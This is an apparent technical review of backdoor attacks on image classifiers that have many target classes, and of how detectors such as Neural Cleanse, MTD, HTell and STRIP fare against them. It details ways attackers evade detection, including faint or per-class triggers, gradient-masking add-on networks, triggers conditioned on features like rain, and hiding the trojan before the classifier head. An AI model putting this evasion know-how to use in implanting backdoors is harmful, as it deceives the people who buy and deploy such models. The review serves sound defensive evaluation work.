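In a November 2025 study, Wang, Tian and colleagues trained ResNet18 models on CIFAR-10 and varied the number of target classes that shared a trigger, a white square of 3 × 3 pixels. They poisoned 5% of the training data. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and looks for one with an unusually small norm. With one target class, the norm of its reconstructed trigger was far below the others, and Neural Cleanse identified the class and removed the trojan. With more than one, the norms were similar across all ten classes, and Neural Cleanse classified the models as clean.

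Neural Cleanse is designed to find small, solid patches like this one, so the trigger's shape can't explain the failure. The median rule's breakdown point can't explain it either, at least for the models with two targets, because the rule would have flagged two classes out of ten if their norms had been small. The norms of the target classes must have stayed close to those of the other classes, as expected if no small patch works on nearly every picture.

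Neural Cleanse sometimes succeeded against attacks with two targets. In a separate experiment, Wang, Tian and colleagues measured the ASR that remained after each defence tried to repair the model. With two targets and 0.6% of the data poisoned, the ASR after Neural Cleanse averaged 30.3% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 29.9 points. With ten targets, the average was 68.1%, with a standard deviation of only 10.8 points. They attribute spreads as wide as the two-target one to defences that occasionally succeed. An evaluator who trains a single two-target model could therefore report that the defence worked or that it failed.

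### Tests with a trigger for each target

Evidence for the other mechanism is weaker than the papers suggest. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) trojaned a classifier that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, and gave every class its own trigger. Each trigger was a black-and-white patch that covered 3.8% of the picture, and similar classes had similar patches, so learning one helped the network learn others. The researchers poisoned 2,000 pictures, two per class and about 0.15% of the training data, and the ASR averaged 80.1% across all classes.

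They also tested Neural Cleanse, but only as a repair method. They report no anomaly index, so their figures don't show whether it would have flagged the model. After the repair, the average ASR was still 70.1%. They argue that comparing classes is a poor way to inspect a model in which every class is a target, which agrees with the calculation above. Their results don't test that argument, though, because three repair methods that don't compare classes did no better, leaving the ASR between 70.3% and 73.9%.

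Classes also varied widely around the 80.1% average. With 2,000 poisoned pictures, the ASR was 0% for at least one class and 100% for others, with a median of 98%. A class that the trojan failed to infect would resemble the clean classes in the seven-of-ten example. It might be an outlier, but in the direction that Neural Cleanse ignores.

In *Marksman Backdoor*, Doan, Lao and Li (2022) let the attacker control training as well as the data. A second network generates a faint pattern for any picture and target class the attacker chooses. The trojaned models scored below 2 on Neural Cleanse's anomaly index on all four data sets, which ranged from handwritten digits to Tiny-ImageNet.

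The target classes behaving alike is only one possible reason for that result. The trigger patterns cover the whole picture and change no colour value by more than 0.05, and Neural Cleanse often misses faint triggers even when they have only one target. The patterns also differ from picture to picture, so there may be no single patch for the search to find. Doan and colleagues compared the trojaned models with clean ones but not with a single-target version of the same attack, so their test can't distinguish between these explanations.

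Such a comparison exists for another faint trigger. Xue, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, hid triggers in the red, green and blue channels of an image. In one version, each channel had a different target class, so three of the ten classes were targets. The highest anomaly index on CIFAR-10 was 1.65, against 1.32 for a clean model, and Neural Cleanse did not flag it. Another version had only one target class and required the trigger in all three channels. Its highest index was lower, at 0.81.

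The miss on CIFAR-10 was probably due to the trigger, which slightly changes the image's frequencies. A search for small patches is badly suited to finding such a change. The number of targets doesn't explain the miss, because three small norms out of ten would have stood out, as they did in the worked example, and the model with one target also evaded detection.

On ten classes from TinyImageNet, Neural Cleanse flagged the model with three targets. It named classes 0, 2 and 7, but the real targets were 0, 1 and 2. Xue and colleagues still describe the attack as robust, because the reconstructed triggers looked nothing like the real ones and the attacker could still use class 1. That is fair if the defender wants to repair the model or identify every target. But a buyer who only has to decide whether to accept the model just needs to know that it is trojaned, and Neural Cleanse detected that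 correctly.

### Small triggers that the search misses

All the norms can also stay large because the search misses small triggers. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2020) attached a tiny network called TrojanNet to trained classifiers. Each class had its own 4 × 4 pixel trigger, and the ASR was 100% on every image task they tried, including a face classifier in which all 1,283 classes were targets.

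A patch of at most 16 pixels was therefore enough for any class, so an ideal search would have returned small norms for all of them. Neural Cleanse instead returned patches as large as those for clean classes. On traffic signs, it gave the model an anomaly index close to that of a clean model, but it flagged a BadNets model and a model made with the method of Liu and colleagues.

The search failed because it improves a patch in small steps using the gradient, which indicates how the model's output would respond to a slight change in the patch. Tang and colleagues trained the extra network to output zero for anything other than an exact trigger. A nearly correct patch therefore has no more effect than a random one, and the gradient doesn't indicate how to improve it. The same design should hide a single infected class just as well, so TrojanNet is evidence of a weakness in the search, not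 in comparing classes.

The extra network can itself expose the attack. It adds neurons, connections and a layer that merges its output with the classifier's, so a buyer who specified the architecture could notice the additions. Tang and colleagues also searched for the smallest input that strongly activates a single neuron. For a neuron in TrojanNet, that input revealed where in the picture the trigger goes. They call this result preliminary, and it doesn't establish how often such a search would raise false alarms on clean models.

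### What happens to other signals

Counting how often a model gives each answer can expose a trojan, but like Neural Cleanse, it depends on the trojan favouring some classes over others. Suppose an otherwise accurate model receives 1,000 pictures, 100 from each of ten classes, and 10% of the pictures in each class carry the trigger. A single-target attack on "bird" produces 190 bird labels and 90 of each other label. An all-to-all attack produces 100 of each, because every class loses ten pictures and gains ten. Wang, Tian and colleagues say attacks with many targets are hard to detect partly because this spread of mistakes resembles natural errors, although none of the six defences they tested counts labels.

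Using every class as a target also leaves fewer poisoned pictures in each one. If an attacker poisons 5% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures in a single-target attack on the "bird" class, that class contains about 2,500 poisoned pictures alongside roughly 5,000 real birds. An all-to-all attack with the same number of poisoned pictures puts about 250 in each class. Some defences check whether the features of one class split into two groups, and a smaller poisoned group is harder to separate from ordinary variation.

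Schneider and colleagues describe an extreme case, with two poisoned pictures in an average class of about 1,280. They point out that SPECTRE, which removes suspicious training pictures, is designed to do so in only one class, so it could remove at most 0.1% of the poison. A curator also can't protect an important class by inspecting that class alone. When Schneider and colleagues poisoned one picture in each of 100 classes and several thousand more across the other 900, the average ASR for the 100 classes rose above 70%.

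MM-BD also compares a class with the others in the model. If those classes are infected and have large logit margins too, the largest margin may not stand out. None of the studies above tested MM-BD, so this is a prediction.

Some training-time defences weaken gradually as the number of targets grows. One called the Victim and the Beneficiary assumes, like Anti-Backdoor Learning, that the network learns poisoned examples unusually quickly. In tests by Wang, Tian and colleagues with 5% poisoning, the ASR after this defence was 0.7% for one target, 4.6% for two, 58.9% for five and 85.4% for ten. The loss on poisoned examples dropped quickly in early training when there was a single target, but with ten it was higher than the loss on clean examples.

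Anti-Backdoor Learning nevertheless worked well when little of the training data was poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to below 4% for every number of targets from two to ten. At 0.6%, the ASR for ten targets was still 44.1%. Wang, Tian and colleagues' general finding that existing defences fail against these attacks therefore depends on the poisoning rate.

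### What other detectors can still see

A separate trigger for each class is easier to detect in individual inputs than a shared one. IBD, an input-level detector, amplifies some of the model's parameters and checks whether the model's prediction for a picture changes. Predictions for ordinary pictures usually change quickly, but a picture with a single-target trigger tends to keep its label because the network relies heavily on the trigger. With a shared trigger and several targets, the label also depends on the picture's content, so predictions for triggered pictures become unstable too.

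Wang, Tian and colleagues compared separate triggers with a shared one. They used IBD to find suspicious training images and then made the model unlearn them. With separate triggers, the ASR fell below 40% whether there were two, five, eight or ten targets. With a shared trigger, it fell to 5.9% for two targets but was still 43.0% for five, 51.6% for eight and 72.5% for ten. Whether an attack defeats this detector therefore depends on whether the targets share a trigger, not just on how many there are.

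Detection also depends on how visible the trigger is. STRIP, another input-level detector, mixes each incoming picture with clean ones and flags it if the predictions stay unusually consistent. Schneider and colleagues tested STRIP on their patches and on a coloured pattern blended over the whole picture. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.879 for patches and 0.687 for blended patterns. AUC here is the probability that the detector scores a random triggered picture above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. With false alarms on 10% of clean pictures, STRIP would miss 39% of the patches and 68% of the blended patterns.

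STRIP barely separated Marksman's triggered pictures from clean ones. Marksman also has a trigger for each target, but its patterns are much fainter and may not survive when STRIP blends pictures together. Doan and colleagues also tried Spectral Signature, which looks for outliers in the features. They gave it 5,000 clean pictures and 500 triggered ones per data set, and the scores of the two groups overlapped.

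### What the attacker gives up

Infecting many classes is usually harder than infecting one, and it can lower the ASR, lower benign accuracy or require more poisoned data. Tang and colleagues measured the first two effects with ordinary BadNets poisoning on traffic signs. As the number of targets increased from one to eight, the ASR fell from 97.4% to 52.3%, and the loss of accuracy on clean signs grew from 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points. On a set of celebrity faces, the ASR fell from 98.4% to 57.1% and the loss grew from 3.4 to 5.9 points.

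The table compares simple attacks, which give each class an unrelated patch, with the two attacks that Doan and colleagues and Schneider and colleagues designed to reduce the loss of benign accuracy. The final column shows the change in benign accuracy from a clean model, in percentage points.

| Attack | Data set | Targets | Poisoning rate | ASR | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated patches | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10% | 48.7% | −0.7 |
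| Unrelated patches | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50% | 99.0% | −5.8 |
| Marksman | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10% | 100% | −0.5 |
| Unrelated patches | ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.16% | 0.1% | +0.5 |
| Unrelated patches | ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.62% | 100% | +0.9 |
| Universal Backdoor | ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.16% | 80.1% | +0.5 |
| Universal Backdoor | ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.62% | 95.7% | +0.4 |

On CIFAR-10, an attacker who poisons data with unrelated patches has to choose between a trojan that works about half the time and one that lowers accuracy by nearly six points. Marksman avoids this tradeoff, but the attacker has to control training, or at least build the trigger generator with their own model first. On ImageNet, neither attack reduced accuracy. The unrelated patches worked either almost perfectly or hardly at all, and the network learned them only after about 70 passes through the data, when it had begun to overfit.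 Even a trainer unaware of the trojan would probably have avoided it by stopping earlier.

The Universal Backdoor becomes less effective on ImageNet as the number of classes grows. With 12,000 poisoned pictures, its average attack success rate (ASR) was 99.7% on 2,000 classes, 91.8% on 4,000 and 47.3% on 6,000. A less visible trigger also needs more poisoned pictures. On the original 1,000 classes, the blended version had an ASR of 0.4% with 2,000 poisoned pictures and needed 8,000 to pass 90%.

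A shared trigger also lowers the ASR when little of the data is poisoned, but the attacker can recover some of the loss by assigning classes more carefully. With five targets on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% of the data poisoned, Wang, Tian and colleagues used this method to raise the ASR from 50.7% to 73.0%. At 1% poisoning, it was 87.7%. Accuracy on clean images stayed within half a percentage point of a clean model's. Older, simpler attacks with many targets often failed, but that isn't a good reason for an evaluator to dismiss all such attacks.

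The choice of mapping didn't help at very low poisoning rates on a harder data set. With 200 classes from Tiny-ImageNet and 0.5% poisoning, both the simple attack and the improved one failed to implant the trojan.

### Triggers that work only on some pictures

An attack with one target class can defeat the comparison between classes if its trigger works on only some pictures, such as those from one source class. In *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023) introduce a trigger that works on pictures from any class, but only those with some harmless feature, such as rain on a traffic sign or glasses on a face.

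Suppose the white square makes the model label a picture "bird" only if the picture shows rain, and 20% of the pictures do. Neural Cleanse then has to find a different and probably much larger patch that also works on pictures without rain, so "bird" looks like a clean class. The other nine classes are clean in this case, and the comparison fails because the search never measures how easy it is to get the label "bird" on rainy pictures alone.

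Ma and colleagues tested this on traffic signs with rain and on faces with glasses. Their trigger was a plain white square, which Neural Cleanse is usually good at finding. They trained 20 models and ran Neural Cleanse 20 times on each. It missed the trojan every time, and the average anomaly index for each group of models was between 1.55 and 1.72. The pictures used for the search included a few with the harmless feature, but these were not enough to reveal the trojan.

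If the inspector guessed the feature and searched with only rainy pictures, the target class should stand out again, but there are many possible features. Searching separately for each pair of classes should help against all-to-all attacks, but it doesn't solve this problem because every class contains both rainy and dry pictures. MOTH, a repair method that reconstructs triggers for pairs of classes, left the ASR at 91.6% for one set of traffic-sign models. For another set, it reduced the ASR to 0% but also cut accuracy on clean signs to 47.4%, compared with 98.2% for a clean model.

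Attacks limited to one source class don't always escape detection. In the MM-BD study's CIFAR-10 tests, Neural Cleanse detected nearly all the BadNets models attacked this way. The trigger may have worked on other classes too, since a network that learns to associate a square with "bird" from pictures of trucks may also do so when the square is on a cat. Ma and colleagues checked for this leakage, and in one of their traffic-sign models the trigger worked on 99.2% of rainy pictures and 0.6% of the others. A smaller network learned the distinction less well, at 92.8% and 4.2%. A paper that claims a source-limited attack should report both rates, because a trigger that also works on the wrong pictures makes the target class easier to find.

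MM-BD doesn't use pictures, so the condition on rain shouldn't hide the target in the same way. It detected seven of ten models with this kind of trojan. The three it missed had a somewhat lower ASR, about 92%. Ma and colleagues noticed this and trained ten more models with the ASR held to around 90%, all of which MM-BD missed.

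## Testing each class without comparing it to the others

If no class in a model stands out, a detector needs a standard from outside the model. This can be a fixed threshold based on how triggers work, measurements from clean models, or a classifier trained on many clean and trojaned models. An operator can also ignore the classes and check each input as it arrives. Wang, Tian and colleagues note that most existing defences address single-target attacks, so there is less evidence on other attacks.

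### Pasting a recovered patch onto other pictures

*Defense Against Multi-target Trojan Attacks* (Harikumar, Rana and colleagues, 2022) presents both an attack with many targets and a detector for it. The attack gives each target class its own trigger, a small square of random colours that works anywhere in the picture. On CIFAR-10, with seven target classes, the triggers worked on every picture, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most 0.6 points.

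Unlike Neural Cleanse, the new detector, Multi-Target Defense (MTD), starts from a single picture:

1. Search for a small patch that moves one clean picture into a chosen class.
2. Paste that patch onto a second set of clean pictures, taken from all the classes.
3. Measure how widely the model's labels for those pictures are spread.
4. Repeat this for other starting pictures and for every class.

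A patch that makes a clean model classify one image of a truck as a bird usually depends on details of that truck and has little effect on an image of a cat. When the model is trojaned, some searches for such a patch find the trigger, which makes the model classify almost any image as a bird.

MTD measures the spread by its entropy. If pᵢ is the share of pictures that the model puts in class i, then

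H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The entropy is 0 bits if every picture gets the same label. With ten classes, it reaches its maximum of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, if the labels are evenly spread.

A real trigger may fail on a small share of pictures, δ. For a given δ, the entropy is highest when the failures are spread evenly over the other C − 1 classes, so a trigger that fails on no more than δ of the pictures has an entropy of at most

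−(1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ) − δ log₂(δ/(C − 1)).

With ten classes and a 10% failure rate, the first term is 0.14 and the second is 0.65, so the threshold is about 0.79 bits. With 1,000 classes, the threshold is 1.47 bits and the maximum possible score is 9.97. MTD flags a class if any of its patches scores at or below the threshold. The other classes don't affect the result, so the test can work even if all of them are infected.

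The formula guarantees that a working trigger will score below the threshold, but a clean model's patches may also score below it. MTD takes the threshold from an earlier detector called STS, which flagged a clean CIFAR-10 model in the same study.

### How good the results are

Harikumar and colleagues report a perfect F1 score of 1.0 for MTD on all four data sets, and 0.0 for Neural Cleanse. But each data set had only one clean model and two trojaned ones, so a detector that flagged all three would have an F1 score of 0.8. MTD raised no false alarms on the four clean models, but four are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 50%.

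Neural Cleanse missed all eight trojaned models and flagged all four clean ones. Its misses are unsurprising on the three data sets where about 70% of the classes were targets, because the median rule fails once half the classes are targets. On YouTube Face, only about 30% were targets, so the rule should still have worked if the search had found the small patches. That failure and the four false alarms suggest that the search or its settings didn't suit these models.

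MTD is weaker at identifying the target classes. Its class-level F1 was 1.0 on CIFAR-10, but 0.77 to 0.81 on traffic signs and 0.43 to 0.46 on YouTube Face. Naming every class as a target would score about 0.82 when 70% of classes are infected and 0.46 when 30% are, so MTD did no better than that on signs or faces. Harikumar and colleagues explain that a trigger's shortcut to one class also leads to similar classes, such as another speed limit. For handwritten digits, they report scores of 0.92 and 1.0 in one table but 0.82 and 0.93 in another, apparently for the same models and threshold.

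MTD also depends on limiting the size of the trigger it searches for. The search may change only a region a quarter as high and a quarter as wide as the picture, or 8 × 8 pixels on CIFAR-10. When the researchers removed this limit, both F1 scores for the model they tested fell from 1.0 to 0. Without the limit, the search can probably find a change specific to the picture more easily than it finds the trigger. If the trigger is larger than the region, MTD may recover only part of it.

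The region's position also matters if the trigger works in only one place. In a test on an ordinary BadNets model, the researchers assumed they knew where the trigger was. When the position is unknown, they suggest trying nine positions. With 20 starting pictures, MTD needs 180 searches for ten classes and 19,980 for 1,000, and trying nine positions multiplies these numbers by nine.

MTD is also unsuited to all-to-all attacks. If the trigger moves every class to the next, the predicted labels for a balanced set of pictures stay balanced, and their entropy is still 3.32 bits. The shared trigger that turns animals into trucks and vehicles into birds scores 0.97 bits, which is also above the threshold. MTD would therefore pass both models even if its search recovered the exact trigger. Pasting the patch onto one class at a time should help, but the inspector would have to count only the pictures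 whose labels change, because a useless patch leaves every truck labelled "truck", which also gives an entropy of zero.

Harikumar and colleagues conceded that MTD may miss a trigger that works on only part of a class, such as black cats, but thought such a trigger would be very hard to create. A year later, Ma and colleagues created triggers that worked only on traffic signs in the rain or on faces with glasses.

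### A threshold of one half

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, also test whether a change to one picture works on others. For each picture, they search several times for the smallest change that alters its label, then calculate the share of the other pictures that get a new label from at least one of those changes. The average of these shares is the expected transferability (ET). They flag a class as a target if its ET is above ½.

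The threshold comes from considering two random pictures. Let M be the probability that each picture's change works on the other, and N the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases, only one of the two changes works, and it is equally likely to be either. Therefore

ET = M + (1 − M − N)/2 = ½ + (M − N)/2.

ET is above ½ exactly when M is larger than N. A trigger that works on nearly every picture makes M large. In a clean model, N should be larger because most pairs of pictures need different changes. This has been observed in typical classifiers but not proven for all of them.

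Xiang and colleagues mainly tested models with two classes, where comparing classes can't work. Their search for patches identified every target class in 103 of 105 trojaned models but also flagged 14 of 145 clean ones. Their search for faint patterns succeeded on 136 of 145 trojaned models and raised no false alarms. They tested far fewer models with more classes. The highest ET was between 0.65 and 0.99 in nine trojaned models with one to three targets, and at most 0.27 in three clean models. The median rule would also work with three targets in ten or more classes, so this doesn't show that ET works when most classes are infected.

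ET should fail on all-to-all attacks for the same reason as MTD. The trigger turns only one class into "bird". With ten classes, both pictures in a random pair come from that class about one time in 81, so the trigger barely raises ET. ET also takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 classes and one picture from each, it must search 999,000 combinations of picture and target, each several times.

In *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues run two searches for each class. One looks for a single patch that changes the labels of all pictures outside the class but not the labels of pictures in it. The other takes each picture outside the class and looks for a separate patch that moves it into the class. If the class is a trojan's target, both searches should find the trigger and produce similar internal features. With a similarity threshold of 0.7, the method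 classified 82 of 85 trojaned models and 84 of 85 clean ones correctly, compared with 48 and 54 for Neural Cleanse.

Some of those trojaned models had two targets, but the main results don't separate them from the rest. The threshold may not work for other models, because Xiang and colleagues found that the similarity in clean models varies with the architecture and falls as the number of classes grows. The method is also poorly suited to all-to-all attacks, because their trigger changes how the model classifies pictures in the class that the first search has to leave alone.

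*UMD* (2023) describes a detector that infers which source class leads to which target, without assuming how many such pairs there are. It covers attacks in which each source class has one target, including all-to-all attacks. It does not cover attacks with a separate trigger for every class, because in a ten-class model an image of a truck could then be misclassified as any of the other nine classes. Like the pairwise version of Neural Cleanse, UMD must consider 999,000 pairs in a model with 1,000 classes.

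### Comparing patch sizes with a clean model

In the earlier example, the infected classes had norms of 11 to 14, while every class in the clean model had a norm of at least 55. A buyer who knew the clean norms could set a threshold of 30 and flag the model whether three classes or all ten were infected.

Xiang and colleagues' measurements support this idea for two-class models. When the models shared a data set and an architecture, the norms generally distinguished target classes from clean ones. But no single threshold worked in every case, partly because larger pictures need larger patches. To set a threshold, the buyer therefore needs clean models that closely match the suspect one, and a buyer who can train those may not need to buy a model.

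Comparing norms with a clean model's should catch an attack that uses a separate trigger for each class. It will probably miss an all-to-all attack, whose norms resemble a clean model's, unless the buyer searches each pair of classes. Even without searching pairs, Neural Cleanse took over 24 hours on a vision transformer with 200 classes in tests by Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*. If the time grows in proportion to the number of classes, a model with 1,000 classes would take more than five days, and the buyer has to search the clean models too.

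A two-sided outlier test, which also flags unusually large norms, needs no clean models or extra searches. It flags the earlier model with seven infected classes but misses the one with five, whose highest index is 0.91.

When all ten classes are infected, the test flags the model because the norms are so close together that the class with a norm of 14 has an index of 2.7, although the median is 12. In the clean example, the class with a norm of 70 had an index of 2.6, so the test would flag that model too. If clean norms were independent and normally distributed, a two-sided threshold of 2 would flag about 37% of clean models with ten classes, 99% with 100 and nearly all with 1,000. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the test would still miss an all-to-all attack that leaves no outlier among the norms.

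### Comparing responses to random features

Yu and colleagues' detector, HTell, compares models much faster. The last part of a classifier, called its head, turns internal features into class scores. HTell feeds the head random numbers in place of features and averages the probability it gives each class. A single-target trojan tends to enlarge the range of features that the head assigns to the target class, so the average for that class is unusually high. Using a fixed threshold for each architecture, HTell detected 99.0% of 4,850 trojaned models and flagged 2.1% of 426 clean ones.

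An all-to-all attack may not raise the average for any one class, so Yu and colleagues use a variant, HTell-SIM, that compares the whole set of averages with that of clean models. If the clean averages for three classes are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the suspect model's are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the highest value is the same in both sets, but their cosine similarity is only 0.76, compared with 1 for identical sets. The paper's formula flags a model when the cosine is above a threshold, which makes sense only if "cosine" means a distance rather than a similarity.

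The table combines the results on all-to-all models for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. BARBIE also examines a model's last layers, and DQ-SIM compares statistics of the final layer's weights with those of clean models.

| Detector | All-to-all models detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HTell-SIM | 693 of 700 (99.0%) | 8 of 210 (3.8%) |
| BARBIE | 592 of 700 (84.6%) | 120 of 210 (57.1%) |
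| DQ-SIM | 550 of 700 (78.6%) | 66 of 210 (31.4%) |

The models covered seven architectures and ten attacks, so this evidence is much broader than the MTD study's. However, Yu and colleagues chose the settings using other clean and trojaned models, and a buyer may have no trojaned examples. HTell-SIM also can't identify the target classes, and the study didn't test it on separate triggers for every class. A buyer who doesn't know the type of attack would have to run both versions of HTell, which could raise the false-alarm rate to about 6%.

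HTell took an average of 15 milliseconds on models with 200 classes, while BARBIE took more than five hours. The head scores all the classes at once, so testing a model with 1,000 classes shouldn't take much longer. But an attacker who knows about HTell can leave the head unchanged and put the trojan in earlier layers. In single-target tests, this reduced the detection rate to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on traffic signs. Feeding the random numbers into the network one block earlier raised the rate to 92.1% and 89.3%.

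*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) also reports using cosine similarity to separate all-to-all models from clean ones. For a buyer with no trusted clean models, it compares all the models in a collection and flags those least like the rest. Like comparing classes, this can fail, because if most of the collection had similar trojans, the clean models would be the outliers.

*Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks whose neurons communicate in pulses. It argues that a defender who knows enough about the task can set one threshold for any number of target classes. Its all-to-all test used only ten clean and ten trojaned models, and the trigger worked just 64% of the time on average.

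### Training a classifier to recognise trojaned models

A defender can train many clean and trojaned models and then train a second classifier to tell them apart, instead of choosing a threshold for one measurement. Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) does this. Universal Litmus Patterns (ULPs) are a small set of artificial images that the defender optimises together with such a classifier, which then uses a suspect model's outputs on those images to detect a trojan. Wang, Zhang and colleagues object that MNTD's training set could take a lot of resources to build and that the detector may not work on unfamiliar architectures.

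*TRIGS* (Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed, 2024) generates two pictures for each class of a model, one that maximises the class's score and one that minimises it. The trigger often leaves visible marks in these pictures, even in those for classes other than the attack's target. *TRIGS* then trains a second classifier to recognise trojaned models from the pictures or their pixel statistics.

The table compares the detectors' AUCs. The TRIGS row gives the best of its four versions for each data set.

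| Detector | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIGS | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| MM-BD | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| ULPs | 0.64 | 0.74 | Not completed |

Hussein and colleagues could not reproduce the original ULP results, even with the published code, so the ULP figures may understate how well the method works. On ImageNet, they abandoned ULPs because the training took too much computation and didn't converge.

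TRIGS also takes a lot of computation. Its ImageNet detector learned from 500 clean and 500 trojaned models. At two pictures per class, that means optimising two million pictures before inspecting any suspect model, and another 2,000 for each one inspected. The version that uses pixel statistics reduces the pictures to 33 channels of data, but still has to generate them. On Tiny ImageNet, cutting the number of training models from 1,000 to 250 did little harm, but 100 was sometimes too few. When the suspect models had a different architecture from the training models, the AUC was between about 0.8 and 0.9.

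Each trojan in the TRIGS tests had a single target class. *UMD* argues that detectors of this kind need to know the type of attack to create suitable training models. A defender could add all-to-all models and models with a trigger for every class to the training set, but the AUCs above don't measure how well that would work.

### Checking inputs instead of classes

An operator can check pictures for triggers as they arrive. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the test described earlier, which blends incoming pictures with clean ones. The model is usually unsure about a blend of a truck and a cat, but if the truck has a single-target trigger that survives the blending, the model still confidently answers "bird".

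STRIP calculates the entropy of the model's class probabilities for each blend and averages the results. MTD instead measures the spread of labels across pictures. STRIP's calculation also differs slightly from its own description, which emphasises how much the predicted labels vary. If the model confidently gave four blends four different labels, the labels would vary but the average entropy would be close to zero, so STRIP would flag the picture.

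The operator sets the threshold using only clean pictures. In one CIFAR-10 test, the clean pictures' entropies had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. For a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold should be about 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, at 0.27. Gao and colleagues used 0.28, and STRIP caught every triggered picture in that test.

STRIP can work even when every class has its own trigger, because it checks whether the predicted label stays the same, whichever label that is. Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with ten triggers and ten targets. With the threshold set for 0.5% false alarms, STRIP missed at most 0.1% of the triggered pictures for any target. Yet Harikumar and colleagues found that it failed completely on their CIFAR-10 model with seven targets. They say that STRIP needs the trigger to be away from the main object so that blending doesn't obscure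 it. Their triggers can go anywhere. How well the trigger survives blending may therefore matter more than the number of targets.

As with IBD, a shared trigger with several targets should be harder for STRIP to detect, because the label no longer depends on the trigger alone. Gao and colleagues didn't test an all-to-all attack, but they tried one they consider similar, in which the trigger worked on seven source classes and had one target. The entropies of triggered and clean pictures had different distributions, but the operator would need triggered examples to use the difference. Gao and colleagues left this problem to future work.

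With ten blends per picture, STRIP added 6.1 milliseconds to a classification that took 4.6. The added time depends mainly on the model and the number of blends, even with 1,000 classes, because STRIP doesn't search each class. But the delay applies to every picture, and the operator learns nothing about the model before putting it into service.

*Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (2023) describes a defense that limits how strongly a model's neurons can respond and makes no assumption about the number of source or target classes. The study tested all-to-all attacks with three kinds of trigger, training five models for each, and reports that the defense was generally effective at detecting and correcting triggered inputs.

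### Matching the detector to the attack

Before relying on a "multi-trigger" test, an evaluator should check which class each trigger leads to. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested models with ten triggers, but all ten led to the same class. MM-BD detected 90% of these models, and a modified version detected 98%. Those results are little evidence of how well either version would detect models with ten target classes.

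In the table below, "should" marks a prediction from the detector's assumption, while the other entries describe test results or their absence.

| Detector | What it assumes | Separate trigger for every class | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A minority of classes have unusually small patches | Should miss | Usually missed a shared trigger with several targets |
| Two-sided norm test | Some classes have unusual norms | Should be unreliable | Should miss |
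| Norms compared with clean models | A small patch works on nearly every picture; matching clean models exist | Should catch | Should miss unless it searches pairs |
| MTD | A patch within the size limit sends nearly every picture to one class | Caught eight of eight models with 30–70% of classes infected | Should miss |
| ET | A change that works on one picture works on most others | Caught models with up to three targets | Should miss |
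| HTell-SIM | The trojan changes the head's responses; clean models are available | Not tested | Caught 693 of 700 |
| TRIGS | The trojan resembles those in the training models | Not tested | Not tested |
| STRIP | The trigger fixes the label even after blending | Worked in one study, failed in another | Should often miss |

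## Comparing attacks across defences

The detection results so far come from tests too different to compare. Yu and colleagues ran HTell-SIM on 910 models in their all-to-all tests, while Harikumar and colleagues ran MTD on 12 models with a different kind of trojan. One detector may score higher than the other because of the detector, the trojans or luck. To find out which, an evaluator has to run both detectors on the same models.

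### How researchers have tested defences

In November 2025, Abad and colleagues published a review of 183 defence papers, almost all from nine leading AI and security conferences. Researchers had tested over 73% of the defences on handwritten digits (MNIST) or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes and over a million photographs. Most papers used three data sets and between one and five attacks, and the five most popular attacks all date from 2021 or earlier. Only nine papers reported anything about how stealthy the attacks were.

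The review's conclusion gives the first figure differently, as 73% of defences tested *only* on MNIST or CIFAR-10. This claim is much stronger and hard to reconcile with three data sets being typical.

Abad and colleagues also ran over 3,000 experiments of their own, with five attacks, four architectures and three data sets. They count 16 defences in one place and 15 in another, probably because one of the 15 rows in their list names two defences.

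The table shows how much some of the results changed between CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. The figures are averages at 5% poisoning, in per cent.

| Defence | Approach | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ASR | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | Retrains the model to imitate a fine-tuned copy | 61.8 | 20.5 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
| I-BAU | Searches for triggers and makes the model unlearn them | 38.6 | 25.9 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
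| Trap and Replace | Confines the trojan to one part of the network and replaces that part | 53.3 | 17.9 | 14.4 | 11.0 |
| PDB | Plants a defensive trojan during training | 62.2 | 22.0 | No result | No result |
| Metasift | Picks out clean training pictures | 12.2 | 47.5 | 71.1 | 0.5 |

NAD was among the best defences on CIFAR-100, but it reduced the ImageNet models' accuracy to 0.1%, which is what guessing among 1,000 classes would achieve. A model that gives the same answer for every picture has an ASR of 100% if that answer is the target class and 0% if it isn't, so NAD's 50% ASR doesn't show whether the trojans survived. I-BAU's low ASR on ImageNet is just as uninformative.

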